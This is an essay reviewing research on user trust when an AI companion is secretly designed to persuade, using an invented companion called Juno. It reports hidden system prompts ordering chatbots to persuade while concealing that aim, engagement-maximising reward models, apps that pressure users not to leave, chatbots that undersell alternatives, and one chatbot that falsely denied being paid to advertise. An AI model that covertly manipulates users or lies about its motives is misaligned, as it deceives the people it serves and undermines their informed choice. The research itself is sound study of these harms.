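# What happens to trust when users learn an AI companion was designed to persuade them

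## What an AI companion's persuasive goal is, and what trust means here

An AI companion is a chatbot that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship. It has a steady character and remembers the user, so it can return to a worry mentioned days earlier. Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI are well-known examples, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT also becomes a companion when someone uses it as one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, 33% of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most used general-purpose assistants (68%), and few used purpose-built companions (5%). AI models are also becoming more like companions. The same researchers scored 100 models released between 2023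 and 2025 on how far they befriend the user, and the scores rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale.

The company that runs a companion, its operator, has its own interests. The companion has a persuasive goal if the operator designs it to change what the user buys, believes or does, including how long the user stays. The user did not choose that goal and often cannot see it. Much of the evidence on what happens when users find out comes from chatbots that people used once, in a shop or a political survey, so applying it to companions requires some care.

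### One reply, three goals

In an invented case, Ines talks most evenings to an AI companion called Juno. One evening she writes that the tourists in the holiday flat upstairs kept her awake again. Juno answers, "Four hours' sleep? No wonder you're worn out. You shouldn't have to put up with that noise. Tell me about last night."

A friend might write exactly this. If the operator earns a commission on earplugs, though, the reply gets Ines to describe the problem that the next message will offer to solve. If a campaign for tighter limits on holiday lets is paying for Juno, the remark about what she shouldn't have to put up with begins the argument for those limits. If the operator wants longer sessions, the last sentence prolongs the session as soon as she answers it. An operator with none of these aims could produce the same words, so Ines cannot tell from the text which case she is in.

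### How the goal gets in

The simplest way to give an AI companion a persuasive goal is through a system prompt, a block of text that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts and that the user never sees. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used one in an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults each chatted with a bot about one of 60 policies. The prompt named the position to argue for, told the model to lead with facts and evidence, and added, "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." Among participants who saw no notice of any kind, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation of two to six turns. The researchers had picked issues on which people had proved easy to move, so this figure is towards the high end.

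Training can install a goal without anyone writing it down. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai Research, the company behind a chat app, did this. They labelled past chatbot replies automatically. In the simplest version a reply *r* got the label *y* = 1 if the user wrote back and *y* = 0 if the conversation stopped there. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, then learned to estimate

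R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far),

the chance that a given reply keeps the user talking. In use, the chatbot drafted several candidate replies and the app showed the user the one with the highest R. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. Under such a rule "Tell me about last night" would probably beat "Sleep well", since people tend to answer questions.

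The chatbot in that experiment is long out of date, but developers still train companions on reward models. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a companion built with a reward model that scores how well replies suit individual users, not how long sessions last. Pleasing the user is not in itself a persuasive goal, but it comes close to one when the score is a proxy for something the operator wants. *Echo-N1* also warns of "reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to score well that do not match what users prefer. Operators may also try to influence users when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) documents apps that answer a goodbye with emotional pressure to stay.

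In paid placement, a sponsor pays for its product to appear. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect of placement with and without an instruction to persuade. About 2,000 US readers of eBooks chose a book from a real catalogue, in which the software had randomly marked one title in five as sponsored. When a chatbot showed the sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants picked one, against 22.4% with an ordinary search page and 20% by chance. When the researchers also told the chatbot to steer people towards those titles, the share rose to 61.2%. In this setting, placement had little effect without the hidden instruction. A single session of book shopping is quite different from using a companion, but the commercial motive is the same, and OpenAI has already tested advertising in ChatGPT.

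### What the user knows about persuasion

Most of this research draws on the theory that Friestad and Wright (1994) set out in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. In their model, the target of a persuasion attempt has three kinds of knowledge, which Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, list as topic knowledge, agent knowledge and persuasion knowledge.

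Ines's topic knowledge is what she knows about earplugs, or about the law on holiday lets. Her agent knowledge is what she believes about whoever is addressing her. A companion is an unusual case because she may know Juno's character in detail but almost nothing about the company that runs it. Her persuasion knowledge is what she knows about how people try to influence one another, such as that sellers often sympathise before they make an offer. It also includes noticing when someone is trying to influence her.

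That noticing causes what the literature calls a change of meaning. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, illustrate it with a restaurant's web page that lacks a hygiene grade. A reader who isn't thinking about tactics takes the gap for an oversight, while one who sees why an owner might leave the grade out concludes that the restaurant has something to hide. Likewise, once Ines learns of the commission, she takes "No wonder you're worn out" as the first step of a sale instead of as sympathy. She may also reinterpret weeks of earlier kindness the same way. The 1994 model grew out of advertising and selling, where the two sides usually have less shared history, and it does not settle how far back the reinterpretation would go.

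None of this happens unless users recognise the tactic, and they often don't. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot was actively steering reported any bias. Gurney and colleagues found that people judged a restaurant more harshly for a missing grade when they learned this in conversation than when they saw it on a page, which suggests that conversation can make people more suspicious. The two results may be compatible because an unanswered question shows people that information is missing, while warmer praise for one book than another does not.

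People can also notice that advice is bad without recognizing that it was meant to mislead them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some students an assistant instructed to argue for wrong answers. The students noticed that it was often wrong, but when asked why, they rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) almost as highly as an instruction to mislead (5.9).

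Recognising a persuasion tactic also doesn't have to lead to resistance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of how people fend off influence, says only that detecting a tactic changes its meaning and *may* lead a person to resist. Gurney and colleagues add that people can be open when they think a business is helping them reach their own goals, and sceptical when they think it is putting its goals first. Ines does want to sleep, so we can't predict from the model alone whether she will resent the earplugs.

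### Trust, liking, reliance and persuasive effect

Studies of disclosure measure several things and often call them all "trust". Here, trust means the user's belief that the companion is honest and acts in the user's interest. Liking is how pleasant the user finds the companion, and reliance is acting on what it says. The persuasive effect is the change in attitude or choice that the persuasion attempt caused, which researchers can determine only by comparison with another group or a starting point.

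Ines could score high on some of the four measures and low on others. She might decide that Juno works for the earplug company (low trust) but still enjoy the evening chats (high liking). She might also buy the earplugs it recommended (reliance) when she had already planned to buy that brand (no persuasive effect).

Researchers who study AI advice make a similar distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as behaviour, and notes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) lists trust in an AI agent and liking for it separately from the agent's effects on what people feel, think and do.

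The gap was wide in the experiment with the wrong-headed assistant. Thirty-seven students discussed four questions with it and learned the right answer after each one, so they could see that it had misled them. On a fifth question, 61% still adopted its answer. Afterwards, the students rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. The 61% measures reliance, but the persuasive effect is smaller. Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the fifth question was one each student had felt unsure about. That uncertainty probably helps to explain the result, since people with no firm answer of their own tend to accept the one they are given.

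With human advisers, trust and reliance have even moved in opposite directions. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports an experiment that paired strangers in Pittsburgh as adviser and chooser. The chooser picked one of two prize draws, and nearly everyone in a pre-test had preferred the same one. Some advisers got a prize of their own only if the chooser took the other, worse draw. When those advisers kept quiet about this, 42% of choosers took the worse draw, compared with 76% when they disclosed it. Yet among choosers whose adviser had recommended the worse draw, those who heard the disclosure agreed less that "My advisor prioritized my best interests", the study's measure of trust. The paper attributes the higher uptake to social pressure, since "I gain if you pick B" sounds like a request for a favour and the adviser was standing there watching. A later review,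 *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), adds that disclosing a conflict of interest can also raise trust when people take it as a sign of expertise. A shopping bot seems unlikely to exert the social pressure that a stranger does in person, but a companion that has spent months expressing feelings might.

People can also become more attached to an AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Those with a friendlier, more relationship-seeking version found it slightly less engaging with each session, but grew sadder about ending conversations, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. So if Ines keeps opening the app after she learns about the commission, that is poor evidence that she trusts Juno or even enjoys using it.

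### Three kinds of disclosure

What a user finds out depends on what the notice covers. The samples below are invented for Ines.

| Kind of notice | Sample | What it adds to her knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | "Juno is an AI chatbot, not a person." | What she is talking to |
| Sponsorship disclosure | "Sponsored: the maker of these earplugs pays for this recommendation." | Who paid for the message |
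| Intent disclosure | "Juno's operator has instructed it to persuade you to buy these earplugs." | That an attempt is under way, and its aim |

Ines already knows the first of these facts. The sponsorship notice improves her agent knowledge, but she could read it and still take the sympathy at face value. That kind of notice also doesn't naturally apply to the longer session, which has no outside sponsor. Only the intent notice directly gives her persuasion knowledge.

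Experiments have tested each kind of disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group a banner that read "you are chatting with an AI chatbot". Another group's banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and a card shown to that group before the chat named the policy and quoted the hidden instructions. Salvi and colleagues put a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books and warned participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. That warning partly disclosed the chatbot's intent, which affects how their results should be interpreted.

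How a companion got its goal also limits what the operator can put in a notice. An operator can publish a hidden instruction word for word, but there is no such text for a goal that came from training. The operator would have to describe what it rewarded during training ("we select replies that keep you chatting"), and the user would have to trust that description.

### Where the three views part

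One view is that learning of persuasive intent lowers trust and weakens persuasion, because friendly acts no longer come across as friendly once users recognise them as a tactic. A second is that disclosure changes little, because people see the notice but then decide much as they would have without it. A third is that open persuasion can keep trust, because users object less to persuasion itself than to concealment or an aim that works against them.

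Both of the first two views allow that Ines will think less of Juno, but they disagree about whether she will still buy the earplugs. Defenders of open persuasion ask whether the offence lies in having the aim or in hiding it, and so whether it matters if Juno tells her before she finds out some other way. The answers could also depend on timing, how attached she is to Juno, and how Juno used what she had confided. Suppose she learns of the commission tonight. On the first view, she stops confiding in Juno and doesn't buy the earplugs. On the second, she buys them, perhaps with a lower opinion of Juno. On the third, her response depends on who told her and whether she wanted earplugs.

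## The view that learning of persuasive intent lowers trust and persuasion

According to this view, Ines will trust Juno less and discount its recommendations once she learns about the earplug commission. Researchers have often tested for both reactions using sponsored posts, articles and television programmes. Studies of chatbots came later, and the most direct test of this view took place in July 2026.

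### What notices do on average

In their meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) combined the results of many studies that followed Friestad and Wright's model. Most results showed that people who use their persuasion knowledge do more to cope with a sales attempt and judge the marketer less favourably. The findings varied considerably, so the usual direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

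People can gain persuasion knowledge in many ways besides seeing a notice. To isolate the effect of notices, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 473 effect sizes from 61 papers, which covered 57 separate data sets and about 279,000 respondents. Each study compared people who saw a sponsorship disclosure, such as "This program contains product placement" or the tag #spon, with people who saw the same content without one.

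They expressed every result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive r means the notice raised whatever the study measured. The last column below converts r into the chance that a random person who saw the notice scores higher than a random person who didn't, which would be 50% if the notice had no effect. The conversion assumes equal groups and bell-shaped scores.

| What the studies measured | Average r | Chance of a higher score with the notice |
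|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the persuasive intent | .257 | 65% |
| Recognition that the content is advertising | .255 | 65% |
| Resistance (scepticism, critical thoughts) | .110 | 56% |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −.132 | 43% |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | 44% |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −.023 | 49% |

The first five averages are statistically significant and in the direction this view predicts. Published and unpublished papers gave similar results, so the averages probably aren't a product of journals favoring striking findings.

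Credibility is the closest measure to trust as defined here, because it covers whether people can believe the source or message and includes ratings of trustworthiness and integrity. The drop in credibility is small, with the notice accounting for 1.7% of the variation (r squared). *How Much Have We Learned About Consumer Research?* (Eisend, Pol and colleagues, 2024) reports an average effect in consumer research of r = .28, or 7.8% of variance. Measured by r, sponsorship notices therefore change what people understand about as much as a typical factor in the field changes its outcome, but they change credibility less than half as much.

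The last row fits this view least well. Notices had no significant effect on what people intended to do, and a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, since those studies had nearly 138,000 respondents. Ines, for example, would believe Juno a little less but be about as likely to buy the earplugs. Supporters can reply that most people who see one sponsored post were never going to buy the product, so there is little intention to reduce. They can also point out that the average includes many notices that were vague or overlooked.

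### Wording, timing and awareness

Eisend and colleagues checked whether some notices had stronger effects than others, and the results partly support that second reply. Notices that named the persuasive intent had a larger effect on people's understanding of it (r = .449) than notices that didn't (r = .203). Notices that used the word "advertising" had about twice the effect on whether people recognised the content as advertising (.418 against .204). Recognition also rose more in samples that included only people who were aware of the notice (.396 against .209).

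The plainest notices did not lower credibility the most, so better understanding may not always reduce trust. Credibility fell by .087 when the notice named the intent and by .139 when it did not, a difference that could be chance. Notices with the word "advertising" left credibility unchanged (.008), while the others lowered it by .150. Each figure for plain wording is based on only six or seven results, so the evidence is weak, but the figures suggest that people may give some credit for candour.

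Timing made a much larger difference. When the notice came after the content, credibility fell by .423, compared with .014 for notices at other times, and attitude to the brand fell by .348, compared with .048. With a credibility drop of .423, about three times in four someone told afterwards would rate the message as less credible than someone never told would. The modest average of −.132 therefore combines a large loss of trust among people who found out late, as Ines would, with almost none among the rest. However, this comparison is between studies that also differed in their products, media and samples, and only 15 of the 82 credibility results came from late notices.

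Credibility also fell more for products that people buy without much thought (−.301), which probably include earplugs, than for those they consider carefully (−.036). The harm to brand attitudes shrank by about .04 with each later year of data collection, but the effects on credibility and persuasion knowledge showed no significant trend. People may have got used to seeing sponsored brands without trusting them more.

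### Recognising an advertisement and understanding its purpose

The same meta-analysis offers an explanation of why so many notices have so little effect. It separates two parts of persuasion knowledge, recognising that something is advertising and understanding that someone made it to change what you think or buy. Ines might know that free apps carry advertising and still not connect that with "No wonder you're worn out".

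Eisend and colleagues put both parts into a path model, a set of linked equations that estimates how strongly each variable goes with the next when the others stay fixed. Multiplying the numbers along a route gives the effect that travels by that route. For example, a notice raised understanding directly by .182, and understanding lowered attitude to the brand directly by .188, so this route contributes

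.182 × (−.188) = −.034.

A longer route passes through recognition first, because people who recognise an advertisement are more likely to understand its purpose:

.255 × .294 × (−.188) = −.014.

Adding up all the routes, including those through resistance, credibility and memory, gives a total effect of −.077 on attitude to the brand.

Nearly all of the drop in brand attitude came from understanding the persuasive intent. Understanding had a total effect of −.326, partly because people who understood the intent resisted more (.373) and found the message less credible (−.255). Recognition had a total effect of −.023, which is not distinguishable from zero. It led some people to understanding, which lowered brand attitude, but it also helped them remember the brand, and people liked brands they remembered slightly better, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

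This is probably the best argument for the view in the consumer literature, because it explains the weak average effects without giving up the theory. A "Sponsored" label leaves people to work out the purpose themselves, and many don't. But only the first link in each route comes from random assignment. The link between understanding and dislike is a correlation, and it could run the other way, since people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to suspect its motives. The figure linking understanding to credibility is also based on only four effect sizes. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers told some people the purpose outright and others only the source.

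### A celebrity's coffee and a brand's coffee

If the argument so far is right, a notice should matter most when people would not have guessed the motive. *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa, 2017) tested this with 409 people in the Netherlands. Everyone saw a Facebook feed containing a photograph of the footballer David Beckham with a cup of Illy coffee, posted by either Beckham or Illy. Some people in each group also saw the badge "Sponsored" under the account name. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the post was advertising.

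Illy's post scored 6.07 without the badge and 6.13 among people who noticed it, so they already knew what the badge disclosed. Beckham's post scored 4.98 without the badge and 6.07 among those who noticed it. The badge raised suspicion of the celebrity's post to the level the brand's post drew without one.

The researchers also asked whether the post seemed honest, trustworthy, convincing, biased or not credible, and combined the answers into a distrust score. On Beckham's post, the badge increased recognition, which in turn raised distrust by about a third of a point. The badge had no such effect on Illy's post.

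Boerman and colleagues attribute the difference to a common tendency to assume that what people do reflects what they feel. Readers could think Beckham likes the coffee he posts about, but a coffee company's post is plainly advertising. They also cite a study of Kim Kardashian's Facebook page, in which at least 44% of posts endorsed products and most of those endorsements included a personal story. A companion is more like the celebrity than the brand. Juno has a character and a history with Ines, and most of what it writes sells nothing, so she can easily assume its sympathy has no commercial motive. By this reasoning, Ines would learn more from hearing about the commission than a shopper already talking to a shop's chatbot would learn from a "Sponsored" label.

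One weakness of the experiment as support for this view is that the researchers left 59% of the people who were shown the badge out of the main comparisons because they did not recognise it afterwards. People who notice small badges may be warier to begin with, although a statistical check found no sign of this. When everyone is counted in their randomly assigned group, the published averages work out at 5.65 with the badge and 5.52 without it, which is hardly any difference.

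Second, more distrust did not clearly change what people meant to do. People who distrusted Beckham's post more were less willing to like, share or comment on it, and noticing the badge lowered willingness by 0.27 points through this distrust. But overall, noticing the badge raised willingness by 0.26 points, a difference small enough to be chance, so some other influence evidently offset the distrust. The meta-analysis found a similar pattern, in which credibility fell but intentions did not change.

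### A chatbot with its instructions on show

The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr comes close to the test that the consumer studies lack, because it held the chatbot constant and varied only what people knew about it. It ran in the last week of July 2026, days before the EU began requiring chatbots to tell users they are AI.

Each participant rated a policy on three 100-point sliders before and after chatting about it with a bot. The researchers presented the bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, as outreach from a campaign for that policy. The server never received participants' group assignments, so the bot could not adapt its arguments to the notice.

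The three groups differed in what they saw before and during the chat:

- The 509 people in the control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The 494 in the AI-label group first saw a card headed "AI-generated content". It told them that their partner would be "an AI chatbot, not a person" and that AI had generated all its messages.
- The 497 in the intent group saw the same card with more on it. A highlighted box read "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would argue for. The card added that the bot had orders to keep quiet about this during the chat, quoted those orders, and said that it would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinion.

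Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main message throughout the chat.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the AI-label group and 6.3 in the intent group. Any effect of the AI label on persuasion was very small, and earlier tests of such labels suggest the same. In the control group, 98% already knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. The intent notice halved the persuasive effect. The estimated effect was smaller for all 60 policies, and the researchers found no evidence that the notice mainly put initial opponents of the policy on their guard.

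The table compares the intent group with the AI-label group on the other outcomes. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, which makes outcomes on different scales comparable.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the persuasion attempt | 1–7 | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Perceived manipulation | 1–7 | +0.62 | +0.36 |
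| Counterarguing | 1–7 | +0.49 | +0.31 |
| Support for penalising the campaign | 1–7 | +0.35 | +0.28 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | 1–7 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 0–100 | −5.0 | −0.22 |
| Anger | 1–7 | +0.13 | +0.11 (could be chance) |

On the same scale, the notice reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations. This is the same result as the reduction by half, because the chatbot had moved the control group by only about half a standard deviation.

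The figures are also close to those for sponsorship notices. Converting the correlations from the meta-analysis with the formula

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

gives 0.53 standard deviations for understanding of the intent, −0.27 for credibility and −0.22 for attitude to the brand. The match is rough, since Eisend and colleagues corrected their figures for measurement error and the outcomes are not identical. Still, it suggests that people respond to a chatbot's declared motive much as they respond to an advertiser's.

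Two details make the result stronger than the headline. About a fifth of the intent group could not correctly recall the notice afterwards. If it worked only on those who took it in, we can divide the simple difference between the two groups, 6.66 points, by the extra share who recalled the notice because they had seen it:

6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points.

An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the people who resisted were mostly resisting true information. Learning about the motive was enough to make them give the same kind of evidence less weight, as the view predicts. This may not be good for users, because someone who discounts sound advice based on who paid for it may end up worse informed.

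### Did trust fall?

The experiment did not measure whether people trusted the chatbot. Warmth is closer to liking. Perceived manipulation concerns the bot's conduct, and agreement with "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" concerns its honesty. Each covers part of trust, but neither measures whether people thought the bot acted in their interest. One of the four statements in the penalty score used the word "untrustworthy", but it referred to an organisation that uses such methods.

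These measures all moved toward less trust, but not very far. Warmth in the intent group was about 59 out of 100, still on the friendly side of neutral. Felt deception averaged 2.0 out of 7, against 1.7 with the AI label. Perceived manipulation averaged about 3.2, below the middle of the scale, even though participants had just read that the bot was there to change their opinion. Many of them evidently did not see open persuasion as manipulation. They had also read the notice beforehand, so they had less reason to feel deceived than someone who discovers the instructions later.

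People's judgement of the campaign may matter more to a companion's operator. Unlike the AI label, the intent notice made people think worse of the organisation behind the bot and made them more willing to see it penalised. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* discusses the related possibility that people carry over a bad reaction from one persuasion attempt to others, until they distrust a whole class of messages. If that happened with Juno, Ines would also doubt its advice about her sister or her job, even where no sponsor had an interest.

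### How much one short chat can tell us

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a single short conversation with a campaign that participants had not encountered before. Participants had to stay for at least two turns, so the experiment could not capture those who, outside a study, would read the notice and close the window. Those in the intent group who stayed wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0), so knowing the purpose did not make them leave sooner. However, none of them had a relationship to lose, and the chat relied on evidence, with little of the friendliness that Ines might come to resent.

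The intent card also disclosed the bot's aim, its method and its instructions to conceal the aim all at once, so the design cannot separate their effects. People may have resisted because they knew the bot's aim, or because they learned that it had been instructed to hide that aim from them. If the second explanation is right, an operator who disclosed the same aim but gave no such instructions might meet less resistance.

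Participants saw one card and one banner on one day, whereas Ines would see the notice every evening. The researchers acknowledge that the notice's effect may weaken as users get used to it, and the shrinking harm to brand attitudes in the sponsorship studies gives some reason to expect that.

Finally, half of the persuasive effect remained after a notice far more explicit than anything advertisers normally provide. Participants had seen the bot's instructions and still moved 6.3 points towards its position. The view is therefore right that knowing about persuasive intent reduces persuasion in this setting, but the stronger claim that people stop listening once they know is wrong.

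### Arguing back or resenting the pressure

Counterarguing and reactance are the two main explanations of why people resist a persuasion attempt they know about. In counterarguing, they silently look for flaws in the message and rehearse their own side. In reactance, they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to decide, and they resist to protect it. Reactance doesn't require thinking about the topic, so a person can resent an attempt to persuade them before knowing what the argument will be.

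*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments that warned people of a coming appeal against their views, which allow some comparison of the reactance and counterarguing accounts. Reactance should appear when the warning mentions only an intent to persuade. Five experiments used this kind of warning and measured attitudes after the message. In four of them, warned people were 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned people, while the fifth found no effect. In one of those four, warned people also reported more concern about having their opinions manipulated, at least before the message. But the counterarguing account can also explain the lower persuasion, because people who are on their guard can argue against the message once it arrives.

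Experiments with distraction distinguish the two accounts better. Counterarguing takes attention, so a distraction between the warning and the message should weaken resistance, whereas resentment should survive it more easily. In three experiments, the warning changed persuasion by −1.50, −1.57 and −0.69 standard deviations without a distraction, and by +0.56, +0.12 and +0.06 with one. None of the effects with a distraction was distinguishable from zero. These results fit counterarguing better, although a distraction might also take people's minds off the threat to their freedom. The groups were small, often about 20 people, so the effect sizes are unreliable.

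In five of six comparisons, a warning produced more resistance when the topic would soon affect people, who think harder about such topics. In one of these, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations among people with a stake in the issue and by 0.17 among the rest. Sleep matters to Ines, so she should be a more critical listener. The sponsorship studies complicate this, because credibility fell further in them for products that people hardly think about. Involvement may lead people to argue back more, while losing trust may take very little thought.

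A warning can also temporarily increase agreement. Wood and Quinn found that people warned of a message on a less involving topic tended to shift towards its position before it arrived, especially if they expected an expert. They probably did so because agreeing early spared them the embarrassment of being persuaded later. These shifts generally did not last once people had received the message, so they matter less for a companion that discloses its intent while persuading.

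The chatbot experiment's results also fit counterarguing better than reactance. People in the intent group reported more counterarguing, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the bot in their messages, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. Average anger was low in every group, between 1.7 and 1.9 out of 7. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask whether people felt that the bot threatened their freedom, so low anger is only partial evidence against reactance. They also measured counterarguing after the final policy rating, so some participants may have reported arguing back because they noticed that they had not changed their minds.

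What a notice could do for Ines depends on which explanation is right. If resistance depends on counterarguing, the notice should help her most when Juno argues for limits on holiday lets, because she can check and dispute the claims. It should help less late at night after four hours' sleep, and do little against "Tell me about last night", which makes no claim. If resistance comes from reactance, the notice could also work against that message, because she could resent an attempt to keep her talking without finding any flaw in it. The same is true if resistance comes from a loss of trust, since she could stop believing that Juno asked out of concern. The chatbot experiment provides good evidence that people argue back against an argument, but it did not test whether they also stop answering a friendly question.

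## The view that disclosure changes little

Suppose a small "Sponsored" tag appears under Juno's message about earplugs, and Ines buys them anyway. She may have overlooked the tag, assumed all along that a free app makes its money this way, or read it and thought a little less of Juno but still wanted a night's sleep. People who hold that disclosure changes little can appeal to any of these explanations, and the right one may differ from user to user. A bigger tag could make a difference to Ines only if she had overlooked the small one.

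### Choosing a book from a chatbot with a sponsor

The best evidence for this view is the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. People got both a warning and a label, and more than half still chose a book the chatbot was promoting. Each of the 2,012 participants chose one book to receive from 5,495 titles that Goodreads users had listed among the best of the 2010s and 2020s.

When someone asked the chatbot for a wartime novel, for example, the software fetched the five closest matches and marked one of them at random as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average. The experiment had five groups of about 400 people:

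- **Search page:** participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top and nothing to mark them.
- **Neutral chat:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its catalogue description.
- **Unlabelled persuasion:** hidden instructions told the chatbot to push the sponsored book strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had the same goal, but participants got the advance warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book.
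- **Subtle persuasion:** the chatbot had to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, for instance by describing all the books at similar length.

The researchers divided each chat group among five leading models of the time (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and found no significant differences between the models.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing any bias | Detection accuracy |
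|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Unlabelled persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues predicted that the warning and label would make people choose fewer sponsored books. The share fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

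The transcripts suggest one reason the label did so little. The unlabelled chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and rarely for the others, and they tied the sponsored book to the reader's own tastes far more often. They also undersold the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Participants were most likely to pick the sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did this. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it points to a weakness in labels. A "Sponsored" label beside one book doesn't show the reader that the chatbot is underselling the other four. Juno could likewise label the earplugs as sponsored and say in the same message that white-noise apps rarely help.

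The chatbots also used much the same tactics with the label as without it, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Users chose sponsored books less often when the chatbot hid its persuasion than when a label disclosed it. The chatbots told to be subtle pushed less hard, and 40.7% of their users chose a sponsored book, 14.8 percentage points fewer than in the labelled group. On these figures, an operator that cared only about sales would prefer strong persuasion with a label to gentle, hidden persuasion.

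### Overlooking the notice

Research outside chatbots shows that many people miss disclosures. *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed 21 studies of sponsored content in print, on screen and online. In the studies that measured memory, between 16% and 76% of people shown a notice remembered it. In one study that tracked viewers' eyes during a police series, between 8% and 94% looked at the notice, depending on its type.

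Remembering a notice seems to matter, although forgetting it isn't the same as never having seen it. In one television experiment, a notice affected viewers' use of persuasion knowledge only if they recalled seeing it. People who were more involved in a programme were also less likely to remember the notice, probably because they had less attention to spare. Talking to a companion late at night about a bad week is likely to be at least as absorbing as watching television, so companion users may miss notices even more often.

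The closest chatbot evidence comes from Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, who built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. They told 179 US adults that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, then for a task of their own, and finally for whatever they liked. About a third saw no advertising, another third saw unlabelled advertising, and the rest saw advertising with a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained any. Clicking the link opened a window that listed the advertised products, explained why the user was seeing them and could show the profile the system had built of the user. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the other half the older GPT-3.5.

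About half of the people who had the disclosure link, 29 in all, noticed no disclosure, and only three or four clicked it. In the groups with advertising, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others took the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers look better sourced.

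This may help to explain why people liked the hidden advertising. Among GPT-4o users, the chatbot with unlabelled advertising got the highest ratings for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, above the one with no advertising. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every quality in the questionnaire, but still scored above the advertising-free chatbot on credibility and helpfulness. With only about 30 people in each combination of model and advertising, small differences in these ratings could easily be due to chance.

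People who became suspicious mostly questioned the chatbot instead of using the link. About 18 participants asked it about the advertising or told it to stop, with requests such as "remove the portion about nike, please." GPT-4o tended to comply with such requests, while GPT-3.5 struggled to. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise. The chatbot said it wasn't, and the participant later complained that it had lied.

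The same thing would probably happen with a companion, since asking Juno is easier than opening a settings page. But Juno's answer depends on its operator. In the unlabelled book-shopping group, for instance, the chatbot had hidden instructions not to disclose its aim under any circumstances. A user who relies on the companion to explain its motives may come away more reassured than one who never asked.

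Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, advise users to look for words such as "sponsored", even when they are faint. This advice relies on users to find the disclosure themselves, and a person who has come to a chatbot for emotional support is unlikely to be looking for one.

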